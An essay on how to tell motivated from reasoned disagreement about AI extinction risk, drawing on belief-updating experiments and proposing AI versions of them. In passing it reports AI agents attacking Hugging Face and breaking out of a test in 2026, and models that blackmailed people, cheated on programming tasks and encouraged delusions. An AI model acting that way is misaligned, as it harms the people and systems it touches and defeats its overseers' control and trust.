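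*Why They Disagree* (2025) reaches a similar view of the dispute by using software to extract the arguments of leading AI optimists and pessimists from a popular podcast. It found that the two sides differed mainly over what causes what and what will happen, and much less over moral questions. People can disagree about causes and predictions for a long time without either side refusing to consider the other's arguments, because most of the relevant events haven't happened yet.

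### What forecasters revised by 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how much a larger group changed its forecasts as events unfolded. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040. They used a ten-level scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8, agriculture is a 9 and the rise of humans is a 10.

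The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among individuals, 74 percent stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15 percent rose by more than a level, and 11 percent fell by more than a level. The superforecasters had been less impressed by AI at the start, but their average rose about twice as much, so at least on this question they responded more to nine months of news.

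But the question was about how much AI would matter, and a person can raise that estimate without becoming more afraid. About 70 percent of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public. The survey also ended in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it can't show responses to the attack.

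The participants may still have been revising their views too slowly. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left, the testing organization METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

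### People usually move a little

Psychologists call it a backfire effect when people become more certain of a belief after meeting evidence against it. If this were common, a skeptic who did it would be behaving normally. The best-known case comes from a 2010 paper by political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction saying it hadn't.

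Later researchers had trouble finding the effect again. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, and reported in 2019 that none of the corrections reliably backfired. Nyhan and Reifler then joined them to test corrections of false statements by Donald Trump. His supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs, but their opinion of him hardly changed. A skeptic can likewise accept that AI agents broke out of a test and still think AI is safe, if the agents' good behavior was never her main reason for thinking so.

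Whether corrections work is more contested for scientific subjects. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 75 studies of attempts to correct false beliefs about science and concluded that the attempts didn't work on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that they had combined several kinds of correction study. Even their original estimate was slightly above zero, so neither team's result suggests that corrections generally make matters worse.

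Alexander Coppock helped repeat the death penalty experiment and found that both sides shifted their views in the direction of the evidence. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), he argues that this is the usual pattern and that the two sides move by small, similar amounts. In one experiment he ran with colleagues, newspaper opinion articles moved both Republicans and Democrats toward the writer's view, and much of the change remained a month later.

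This kind of movement is easy to miss for someone who looks only at the gap between groups. If one group starts at 30 on a 100-point scale and another at 70, and both rise by 5, the gap is still 40 points. If Coppock is right, people rarely fail to move at all after receiving relevant new evidence, and even more rarely move against it. But these experiments measured group averages, which can rise even when many individuals don't change their views.

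### Answering the reasons people actually give

People who believe in conspiracy theories have a reputation for ignoring evidence, which many psychologists attribute to needs such as the wish to feel certain or special. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suggested another explanation, that nobody had given these people good enough evidence against their particular reasons for believing.

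In the experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. For some participants, the model argued against the theory by responding to their evidence, while the others discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent in the first group, so a person who began at 80 would typically end at about 64, and the effect remained two months later.

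In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about errors in it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the team had inconsistently applied its rules for screening participants, and that a programming error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analysis covers 2,044 people and still shows a drop of about 20 percent. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

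Members of the original team have also repeated the result. People might trust a chatbot because it has no political or local ties, so one experiment with 955 participants tested whether the messenger mattered. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the dialogues worked even on people who thought they were talking to a human. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 people in which the effect persisted under most of the changes the researchers made to the conversations. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the effect extended to antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are among the oldest.

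The psychologist Robbie Sutton doubts these results show that needs are unimportant. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, he notes that most participants still believed the theory afterward, and he compares such theories to junk food that leaves people hungry. He may be right. A need can help sustain a belief even as evidence weakens it, so even a person who updates could be partly motivated.

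An AI skeptic's failure to change her mind is stronger evidence of motivated avoidance if she has heard a good answer to her own objection. Suppose she thinks that a dangerous AI would need people to keep its power stations running. If a friend tells her only about instrumental convergence and the speed of progress, he hasn't addressed that objection. He would learn more if he gave her a good answer about power stations and she still didn't change her mind. Even with a good answer, he shouldn't expect a 20 percent drop in her belief, because a chatbot can cite records and photographs against a false story about the past, whereas there are no records of machines that don't exist yet.

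### What the summer of 2026 should have changed

The attack on Hugging Face was public and surprising, so it looks like a natural test of who updates. How far someone should have updated depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose a worried researcher thought there was a 90 percent chance of such an incident by the end of 2026 if AI was heading for catastrophe, and a 60 percent chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her probability of catastrophe should rise from 20 percent to 27 percent. A skeptic who put those chances at 20 percent and 2 percent would have a ratio of 10, so his probability of catastrophe should rise from 0.12 percent to about 1.2 percent.

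The skeptic should therefore update *more* than the researcher in terms of odds, because he was more surprised, though he will still sound like a skeptic. The opposite case is the Anthropic employee who said that Jacob Coxon's warning only repeated what everyone there had been saying. A person who had expected all this had little reason to update.

A skeptic may also have an explanation that makes the ratio smaller. Perhaps the agents did what their test rewarded, or Hugging Face had poor security, so the same thing would have happened even if AI were basically safe. These points are reasonable, but an avoider could make them too, and would probably have a new one for each incident. If a skeptic explains three incidents as harmless, and each explanation has an 80 percent chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that all three are right is only about 51 percent. He therefore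 has to take seriously the possibility that at least one incident wasn't harmless, even if he thinks each one probably was.

Few people announced that they had changed their minds. Dario Amodei did in September, when he called on the industry to slow down. Even a public revision like his can be hard to interpret, because people can change their minds about what to do without changing their estimate of the danger. The head of an AI company could rate the risk the same as he did a year ago and favor a slower pace because he now expects powerful systems sooner, or because he thinks his competitors might finally agree to slow down too. Pinker's admission that he had underestimated language models was also a revision, but of a forecast about what they could do.

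Most prominent people have given no earlier estimate of AI risk to compare with their current view. FutureSearch (2026) says that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions and generally don't update the ones they do make. A politician who called AI risk a hoax in September may have put the risk at 5 percent in June, or at zero, or may never have thought about it. Observers who say he learned nothing over the summer are guessing at what he believed before it.

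### Saying in advance what would count

The most useful check is to compare how a person responds to an event with what they said beforehand it would mean, because the comparison doesn't depend on the observer's own opinion of the evidence. If Nora thinks the Hugging Face attack was alarming and Victor doesn't, his calm is mainly evidence that they disagree. But if he wrote in 2025 that an attack of that kind would raise his estimate of the risk to 2 percent, and his estimate is still 0.12 percent, he needs to explain why he didn't raise it.

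A useful statement describes the event, sets a date and gives an estimate for each outcome. Take the median skeptic in the 2023 project, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.1 percent, gave a 1 percent chance that testers would find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and said this would raise his estimate to 1 percent. The rule about averages then fixes what he should think if 2030 passes without such a finding:

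$$\frac{0.1\%-0.01\times1\%}{0.99}\approx0.09\%$$

If the event doesn't happen, he should barely change his odds, and nobody should hold that against him. If it does happen, his odds should be about ten times higher.

People should write these statements down, because their memory of them is unreliable. Tetlock found that after an event had happened, experts often recalled giving it a higher probability than they had. People should also agree in advance on who decides whether the event has occurred. Otherwise, if the event is a machine resisting shutdown, a skeptic can say that it didn't *really* resist, and a worried person can count any program that fails to close.

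Breaking such a commitment isn't proof of avoidance either. Victor may learn that the testers had told the AI to resist, which he couldn't have allowed for when he wrote his statement. He should then be able to say what he would have written had he known, and Nora can ask whether any event would still change his estimate under that version.

Many people won't give numbers, but you can ask them the rougher question of what would make them more worried than they are now. Someone who can't think of anything may be avoiding the subject or may never have been asked before, so it's worth giving them a week and asking again.

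## Experiments that vary the motive and hold the evidence fixed

Suppose two engineers, Maria and Peter, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent. Peter has always thought it very unlikely and has read nothing that changed his mind. Maria would say 20 percent if she went only by what she has read, but her wish that her work not be dangerous has cut her odds to an eighth of what they would otherwise be. Both read a report that they agree is three times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't, and both raise their estimates to about 9 percent. They will agree about later reports too, so an observer could compare their reactions for years without learning which of them is influenced by a wish.

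In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Little (2021) models wishes in one natural way and shows that anyone whose beliefs depend partly on a wish has a counterpart without that wish. The counterpart starts from different assumptions but ends up with the same beliefs whatever news arrives. Comparing how different groups respond to the same information therefore can't show which of them is motivated. Researchers can get around this by changing what people want while leaving the evidence alone, or by finding a message whose value as evidence doesn't depend on what people already believe.

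### The wish as a third term

The economist Michael Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, adds one term to Bayes' rule. If *H* is a claim and *E* is new evidence, then:

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}+\log\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\neg H)}+\varphi\,[m(H)-m(\neg H)]$$

The first two terms on the right are the starting odds and the likelihood ratio, as before. In the third, *m* measures how attractive a conclusion is to the person, and φ measures how much they let this affect their reasoning. If φ is zero, they follow Bayes' rule. In Maria's case the third term is about −2.1, the logarithm of one eighth.

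Maria's wish affected her only once, before the report arrived. In Thaler's model, it would affect her again each time she took in new information, so she would be slower to worry than Peter. But someone who honestly thought such reports were weak evidence would be just as slow, so we couldn't infer the wish from her slowness either.

### Belief as a bet

*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) offers a different account, in which people form beliefs through unconscious decisions. The mind first uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each hypothesis is. It then weighs what the person stands to gain or lose by accepting each one, both if it is true and if it is false, and the person consciously believes the one with the highest expected value. Pascal recommended similar reasoning as a way to choose belief in God, while Rigoli suggests that people already choose their beliefs this way without noticing.

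Suppose an AI executive and a safety inspector each have evidence that puts the probability that a new system is dangerous at 50%. The values below are invented.

| | Value if it is dangerous | Value if it is safe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive believes it is dangerous | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Executive believes it is safe | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Inspector believes it is dangerous | 10 | 6 | 8 |
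| Inspector believes it is safe | −20 | 10 | −5 |

The executive would lose a lot by believing in a danger that wasn't real and gain little by recognizing a real one, so he believes the system is safe. The inspector would blame herself severely for missing a real danger, so she believes the system is dangerous. Fear can therefore make a person more or less likely to believe in a danger, depending on which mistake would be worse for them.

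Rigoli contrasts this with the idea that people give a welcome hypothesis a higher starting probability, which would make them optimistic in general. He thinks the evidence for such optimism is mixed, and that the evidence for an effect of unequal consequences is scarcer but more consistent. In one experiment, people read about a child who often picked apples in an orchard where some were deadly, and estimated the chance that he would pick a poisonous one. They gave higher estimates if his father could put up a fence after hearing their judgment than if the father could do nothing. But they may have given higher estimates than they believed in order to get the fence built.

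Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by describing the same system to two groups and asking both how likely it is to cause serious damage. They would tell only one group that an official will use its estimates to decide whether to add a safeguard. To discourage exaggeration, they would need to pay participants for accuracy and ask for a second, private estimate. If the group that could help prevent the damage also gave higher private estimates, some apparent complacency about AI might come from having no influence over it. Rigoli's paper is theoretical, though, and he acknowledges that psychologists still disagree about how much motives affect beliefs.

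### A message from an unknown source

Thaler's experiment uses a message that tells a Bayesian nothing about whether to trust its source. One of his questions gave the American murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama became president (54 per million people), and asked for the rate in 2016. It went like this:

1. The participant guesses a number that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose Carol, a Republican, guesses 50.
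2. The computer picks one of two sources at random. "True News" is always right and "Fake News" is always wrong. Carol sees a message that the answer is greater than 50, or one that it is less than 50, but not which source sent it.
3. She rates the chance that the message came from True News, from 0 to 10 out of 10.

In 100 cases like this one, Carol should, by her own account, expect the answer to be above 50 in half of them. True News sends half of the messages, so it correctly reports "greater" about 25 times. Fake News also reports "greater" about 25 times, when the answer is below 50. A "greater" message is equally likely to have come from either source, and so is a "less" message. She should therefore trust both messages equally, whatever she thinks of Obama and however wrong her guess was. If she trusts "greater" more, Thaler attributes the difference to motive, because that message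 suggests that crime went up under a Democrat.

He ran the experiment online in June 2018 with 987 Americans who passed his attention checks. He left out 90 who liked both parties equally. The experiment covered nine political topics, including climate change, gun laws, refugees and racial discrimination. Participants earned $3 and a chance of another $10, and accurate answers raised that chance.

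On average, people rated messages that favored their party 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it. The difference was larger among strong partisans and clear on eight of the nine topics. Messages on neutral subjects, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, got ratings in between. People also preferred messages that they had outperformed other participants.

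The average rating on political topics was about 57 percent, so welcome messages got roughly 62 percent and unwelcome ones 53 percent. That is a factor of about 1.45 in odds, about the same effect as a weak piece of evidence. Strong evidence should easily outweigh a motive of that size, and Thaler expects that precise information would bring motivated people closer together.

Participants even trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on political topics. This can happen because someone whose guess is too high often wants the answer to be high, and True News reports that it's lower.

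Thaler's interpretation depends on people giving their real middle guess. Carol might have guessed in a hurry and moved toward her party's view when she saw the question again, which would look like the effect of a motive. People spent about 15 seconds on both welcome and unwelcome messages, so there's no sign that they thought harder about one kind, but that doesn't rule the possibility out. Those who got a chance to revise their guesses also moved more readily in their party's direction, so they weren't just cheering for their party.

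A year later, Thaler repeated the experiment with 1,050 new participants. The difference was 7.1 points on questions with the same wording and 3.5 points on the other political questions. Three of the original topics (crime under Obama, gender, and the media) no longer showed a clear effect. The effect appeared again overall, but its size seems to depend a good deal on the question.

### Good news about other people

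The usual explanation of defensive avoidance is that people reject AI risk arguments because the conclusion is horrible. Thaler's *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) tested whether unpleasantness alone has this effect. He used the same design with more than 1,500 people and added questions such as how many children with leukemia survive for five years. Hardly anyone would prefer the lower number, but few people's politics or self-image depend on the answer.

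| Welcome message | Extra trust compared with an unwelcome one (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Good news about the world | −0.2 |
| News that favors the person's party | 5.3 |
| News that the person did better than expected | 8.5 |

People trusted good and bad news about the world equally. Those whose first guesses were hopeful responded about the same way to both kinds of news, and so did those whose first guesses were gloomy, so the overall result didn't come from optimists and pessimists canceling each other out. In a separate survey, most people expected good news to make others happier but didn't expect it to bias them.

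These results are some evidence against dread as a general explanation for dismissing AI risk. They suggest looking first at what the conclusion would mean for a person's group or self-image. But the leukemia patients were strangers, while extinction would kill the reader and the reader's children. In Ziva Kunda's caffeine study, the women who doubted the article were the ones it threatened personally, so dread may still matter when the danger is one's own.

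An experiment by Kai Barron, cited by Thaler, suggests that a financial stake may not be enough to bias people's reasoning. That is a reason for caution in assuming that the engineer's stock options bias hers, though they are probably worth far more than anything at stake in an experiment, and her job may matter to her for other reasons.

### Thaler's design on AI questions

None of these experiments were about AI, but Thaler's design works for any question with a known numerical answer. Researchers could ask for the length of the longest software task that the best model in the spring of 2026 could complete 80 percent of the time, or what percentage of the AI experts in Field's survey agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives toward self-preservation. If skeptics trust the message "less than your guess" more than "greater than your guess", they are favoring the reassuring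 answer, and the difference can't come from their prior beliefs about AI.

Thaler's design jointly tests whether people reason with a motive and whether the researcher has correctly guessed which answer they would welcome. An investor who dismisses the danger may be pleased to hear that models are more capable than he thought. If half of the skeptics are investors like him and the other half want AI to fail, the effects of their preferences could cancel out and leave no average difference. Questions about accidents or about AI systems disobeying instructions would probably be better, because most skeptics would presumably want the lower number.

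The design can't test beliefs about extinction itself, because nobody knows the probability and True News would have no true answer to report. Researchers could ask what the median superforecaster said in 2022, but that would test what people want to believe about forecasters. Someone could reason fairly about every question that has a known answer and still let a wish influence their estimate of extinction risk.

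### Changing what a conclusion means for a group

Researchers can also vary the motive by changing which side a piece of evidence supports. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people weigh evidence by whether it supports the position of groups that matter to them. He distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which people weigh new evidence by whether it fits what they already believe. The two are easy to confuse because people who follow their group end up with beliefs that match it. The difference should show on a new subject, about which people have no opinions yet. If they weigh evidence by group loyalty, they should still divide along group lines almost at once.

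In 2009, Kahan and colleagues reported a study of opinions about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, which most participants knew little about. Participants who got no further information had similar opinions whatever their cultural values, but among those who read the same balanced facts, opinions differed according to those values.

In an experiment Kahan published in 2013, about 1,750 Americans took a short test of reasoning. He told some of them that people who accept climate change do better on it, which implied that skeptics are closed-minded. He told others that skeptics do better. Participants then rated the test as a better measure of open-mindedness when it made the other side look closed-minded. The effect was strongest among people who had scored well on the test.

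Later research casts doubt on the broader idea suggested by that last finding, that intelligent skeptics are just better at defending a conclusion they like. *Bayesian or biased?*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, found little evidence that analytic thinkers are more politically biased when they revise their beliefs. Their revised beliefs were closer to those of an unbiased reasoner. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand also found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. So a skeptic's intelligence isn't a reason to suspect his objections.

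Researchers could describe the same method of testing whether AI models are safe to two groups, telling one that it makes critics of the AI industry look foolish and the other that it makes the industry's supporters look foolish. If skeptics in the two groups rated the method differently, loyalty might be affecting their judgment.

### Prior beliefs that change with the motive

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that many experiments of this kind change something else along with the motive. They criticize two common designs. In one, researchers keep a study's methods the same but change its reported result, as in the death penalty experiment. In the other, they give everyone the same information but change which political party endorses it.

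The objection also applies to Kahan's reasoning test. Someone who already thinks climate skeptics are closed-minded has an ordinary reason to trust a test that finds they are, because a result that matches her beliefs makes the test seem accurate. She might react the same way even if she had no loyalty to either side. Likewise, an AI risk skeptic who has met many careless critics of the AI industry could trust a method that makes such critics look foolish because it fits his experience.

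A better experiment would change the motive using information unrelated to the subject. *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* (Merola) describes an attempt with more than 2,000 Americans. They answered questions, and about a week later some heard that they had done well or badly, and others that their answers were similar to other people's or unusual. The feedback was false and was meant to raise or lower their self-esteem or sense of belonging. They then played a game in which they learned about unemployment and government deficits from clues that were sometimes wrong. The conference abstract gives the design but no results.

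An AI version could use the same feedback, followed by clues about how often AI systems had disobeyed instructions in tests. If skeptics who felt left out learned less from alarming clues than skeptics who felt accepted, the need to belong would be a plausible cause, because being told that your quiz answers are unusual isn't evidence about AI. Researchers would also have to check that the feedback didn't just distract or annoy people, which could slow their learning from reassuring clues too.

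### Changing the remedy

People may reject a problem because they dislike its proposed solution, a tendency the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called solution aversion in 2014. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, and others about one based on the free market, such as new green technology. Among Republicans, 55 percent of those who read about the free-market remedy believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 22 percent of those who read about regulation. The remedy made no difference among Democrats.

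Liberals showed a similar pattern. Those who favored gun control thought violent home break-ins were less common when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. Campbell and Kay's experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the true effects may well be smaller than reported.

AI risk suits this design because many proposed remedies involve governments restricting private companies. Researchers could give two groups of free-market conservatives the same argument for extinction risk, followed by a proposal for either strict government licensing or safety standards set by private insurers. They would then ask both groups how likely a catastrophe is *if nobody does anything*. A higher estimate from the group that read the more welcome proposal would suggest that a motive was affecting the estimates.

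A remedy can also give people information about the speaker or the problem. Someone who calls for strict licensing may sound like a political opponent, which might make people trust the warning less. Researchers could attach both proposals to the same speaker, and add the unrelated traffic plan suggested earlier to see whether people are reacting to the speaker. A mild remedy may also imply a small problem, since people wouldn't expect an insurance form to stop a superintelligence. That would work against the predicted result and could hide the effect of a real motive.

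### Making the conclusion less threatening

Self-affirmation is a way to reduce a threat without addressing the evidence. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in the 1980s that people want to see themselves as good and capable, and that they can accept unwelcome information more easily after thinking about something else they value in themselves. In a typical experiment, one group writes for a few minutes about a value that matters to them, such as kindness or family, while a comparison group writes about a value that matters less. Both groups then read the same unwelcome message.

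In principle, this design separates the two kinds of dismissal better than the other designs do. Writing about family may help people accept an argument they rejected because it threatened their self-image, but it shouldn't sway people who rejected the argument because they found a flaw in it.

The effects are small, though. In 2015 Tracy Epton and colleagues pooled 144 experimental tests of self-affirmation in health research. It increased people's acceptance of health messages by about 0.17 standard deviations, which would make the typical affirmed person more accepting than about 57 percent of people who weren't affirmed. In 2022 Benjamin Lyons and colleagues reported studies by several research teams, using different exercises and measures, and found that self-affirmation had little effect on political attitudes or factual beliefs.

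An AI study would need roughly 1,100 skeptics to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one for health. Half would write about a value important to them, and then everyone would read the case for extinction risk. Researchers should also give some people a reassuring article instead. If those who wrote about a value accepted both articles more readily, the exercise would only have made them more agreeable.

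A null result would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that most skeptics reached their view by reasoning or that the exercise didn't work. The exercise may work better for an engineer who would be ashamed to have built something dangerous than for a father who is afraid for his children, because writing about kindness does nothing to make the children safer.

### Learning which side to argue

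Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found a way to test for motives without knowing the correct answer. A Bayesian who receives two pieces of information should end up with the same belief whichever comes first. But if one piece creates a motive, the order could matter, because a person who receives it first may ignore unwelcome parts of the other.

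For their first study, Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 Democrats and Republicans and showed them six real ballot proposals, including one for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Every proposal had supporters and opponents among politicians in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show a participant either two Democrats in favor and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposal, either before or after seeing the politicians' positions.

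Little and Nunnari found no evidence of motivated reasoning in any of their stricter tests, and an endorsement from participants' own party had no greater effect when they saw it before the reason. Participants did rate the quality of reasons about 10 points higher out of 100 when the reasons fitted their earlier opinion, and they followed their own party's politicians. Many observers would take both as signs of motivated reasoning, but participants may have followed their party because they thought it usually supports good policies.

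In the second study, participants were randomly assigned to write an argument for or against a proposal. Those who learned their side after reading the information were about 7 percent more likely to say they'd vote for the proposal if they had to argue for it than against it. Among those who learned their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 percent. Their beliefs began to move toward their assigned side while they were still reading, though a memory test didn't clearly show that they remembered the facts that supported their side better.

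Researchers could use this design to study beliefs about extinction directly. All participants would read the same arguments about AI risk and write a short essay defending an assigned side, but only half would know their side before reading. The experiment would show how much people are biased by preparing to argue a side, which matters for company spokespeople and others who debate AI in public. It wouldn't show that ordinary skeptics are defending themselves against dread, because the assignment creates a different motive.

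The test would also miss a wish like Maria's, which affected her starting probability but not how she read the report. Little and Nunnari say that almost no design could detect such a wish, but that it does less harm in the long run because people with different motives will come to agree as evidence accumulates. When the risk is extinction, that evidence might arrive too late.

### Arguments written for one person

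An experiment may fail to find a motive because the participants don't care enough about the subject. *The Fairest Test*, an essay by a political scientist who works on this problem with Patrick Liu, describes experiments in which each participant first says what matters to them. A language model then writes a counterargument to that person's view. Mild counterarguments made people less certain of deeply held opinions, while vicious ones made their opinions more extreme. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* reports results in the same direction from experiments about Obama's health care law.

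A study could ask AI skeptics for their main objections and have a model answer each one in a polite version and a hostile version that contain the same facts. Both would explain why the objection fails, but the hostile version would add that only a coward or a fool could believe it. If people moved toward the answer's position after reading the polite version and away from it after reading the hostile one, the hostility would have caused the difference, and calling skeptics "deniers" would probably be a poor way to persuade them.

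But a reader might sensibly trust an abusive writer less, even about facts. That could explain why the hostile version persuades less, but it doesn't as easily explain why someone would become *more* certain that AI is safe after reading it. Researchers would also have to check how well the model answers each objection, because people whose objections it answered badly would look stubborn.

### From a group to one person

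All of these experiments measure averages. A 9-point difference in trust could mean that every participant favored their own side by 9 points, or that a quarter of participants favored it by 36 points and the rest favored neither side.

Testing someone individually wouldn't settle which kind of person they are. Participants in Thaler's main experiment each rated about nine political messages, roughly half of them welcome. Judging by the uncertainty in his average, the difference between one person's ratings of welcome and unwelcome messages would have a standard error of about 18 points. About three times in ten, someone with no bias would by chance show a difference of 9 points or more in favor of their own side. Maria would have to rate more than a hundred messages about AI to get the standard error down to 5 points, and she would probably work out the purpose of the test long before she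 finished.

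## Whether the same signs apply to people who are concerned

Suppose a young programmer reads about AI and extinction, finds the argument persuasive, and leaves a dull job to work on preventing it. Three years later, her salary, most of her friendships and her idea of herself all depend on the danger being real. If someone publishes a good argument that the danger is small, she has a lot to lose by reading it, and she might close the tab as quickly as the father who didn't want to be frightened. Like dismissal, her concern is considered rather than motivated to the extent that she would give it up if her reasons for it failed.

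### What people might gain by worrying

One mathematician wrote on a forum for effective altruists that her skills could already bring her money, enjoyment, respect and power, so the only thing left to wish for was cosmic significance, which preventing human extinction would give her. She gave up the idea of working on AI safety after deciding that most of her belief in the risk came from biased thinking, including this wish. She knows her motives better than an observer could, but people who have left a belief may remember their reasons for it as worse than they were.

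The wish to belong can be harder to notice. In 2021 the forecaster Eli Lifland discounted early dates for AGI because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased toward them, or had become interested because they already expected AGI soon. He then went to work with people in that group. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows that his median date moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. He thinks one reason was that he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. He may have been conforming to his friends or learning from them, and even he might find it hard to tell which.

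Skeptics have suggested status and income as motives for concern about AI risk. According to Prospect, the AI industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men who make things nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. On this account, calling the technology deadly also means calling its makers geniuses. Big Technology points out that someone who speaks out against an AI company can expect podcast appearances, book deals and job offers from lobby groups, but adds that these rewards don't invalidate the warning.

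Someone who has been ridiculed for twenty years might also like to be proved right. The catastrophe would kill him too, but a smaller incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, could give him that satisfaction.

Another possible motive is hostility to AI companies. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argue that AI threatens the income and standing of writers, artists and academics, who therefore accept weak arguments against it. Their examples are about copyright, the environment and unreliable chatbots, but an illustrator who is angry with AI companies could likewise accept the extinction argument because it would justify shutting them down. Kumar and colleagues add that people like her know a lot about the professions AI may damage.

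### Neglecting reassuring arguments

In November 2025, three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work, published a long attack on the case for extinction risk. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. After someone posted the essay to a forum for effective altruists, one reader called the arguments reasonable but said the founders' business made it hard to read them in good faith.

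Another reader answered that the institute pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and a long argument about salaries followed. One participant regretted that only one comment so far had addressed the essay's substance. These commenters, who mostly take pride in careful reasoning, were doing what Lewis called Bulverism, which is explaining why someone holds a view without first showing that the view is wrong.

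Both sides could answer the charge about money. Matthew Barnett said he had been publishing his doubts since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company, and that people's social groups influence them more than money does. Yudkowsky said he had changed his institute's mission twice, first in 2001, when he told its main funder, who was paying for rapid progress in AI, that somebody might have to work on making it safe. Neither history rules out a motive now, but each man held his view before he earned much from it.

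Ignoring reassuring arguments is only weak evidence of motivated concern. Anyone who works on AI safety has heard many times that people could just unplug the machine, and the surveys of liberals and conservatives found that both sides avoided opposing views at similar rates. Offering a concerned person two pages containing a reassuring argument she hasn't heard would be more informative. She could also take the ideological Turing test by trying to write a case for AI being safe that skeptics can't tell from one of their own.

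### Going easy on speculative steps

Barnett and colleagues object that Yudkowsky and Soares use parables to support a prediction about real machines. The central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that training gives AI systems strange aims that nobody chose, much as evolution "trained" humans to reproduce and they ended up loving ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only genes, which contain little of what a brain learns in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, directly adjusts all the connections in the network. They think gradient descent is more like raising a child in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest, so that the child predictably grows up to condemn it too.

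This is a serious objection, though it replaces one analogy with another. Those who raise it also compare AI systems to genetically enhanced humans and to Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but which can't take over the world either. If long analogies are a sign of motivated reasoning, both sides show that sign.

How Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence from today's models is more revealing. They list cases in which models blackmailed people, cheated on programming tasks or encouraged users' delusions, and say their theory predicts this. But they give little weight to friendly behavior, because companies train models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office. The comparison is a little unfair, since people have long experience with coworkers but none with machines more capable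 than themselves.

Still, the uneven treatment has limits. Suppose a concerned person thinks there was a 95 percent chance of such incidents by now if AI systems have strange aims, and a 60 percent chance if they don't. Then he should multiply his odds on strange aims by about 1.6 because the incidents happened. But if there had been no incidents, he should have cut his odds to an eighth of what they were (5 percent divided by 40 percent). If he would have said instead that the systems were hiding their aims, he can't fairly count the incidents as evidence for his view.

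Barnett and colleagues are also rather uncritical of their own explanation. They say the incidents look human rather than alien because Hitler, whom one chatbot praised, was human. That may be a reason not to call the incidents "alien", but it isn't very reassuring.

The mathematician on the forum suggested checking speculative steps by restating them without words that make a machine sound like a person. A "self-driving car" becomes a "pre-driven car", one whose makers did the driving in advance. She found no argument for AI risk that still convinced her when restated this way. I think the argument from instrumental convergence holds up fairly well. A program that ranks plans by how likely they are to finish a task will give a low rank to plans in which someone switches it off halfway. Whether future systems will rank plans like that is still open, but the restated claim doesn't depend on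 imagining that a machine fears death.

### The charge that no evidence could count against them

Barnett and colleagues mainly accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that fits whatever happens. They write that the two men did not foresee language models or predict that systems this capable would be so easy to make friendly, yet now say their theory was always compatible with both. Barnett and colleagues think a theory that makes predictions about superintelligent machines but none about earlier ones is closer to theology than to science.

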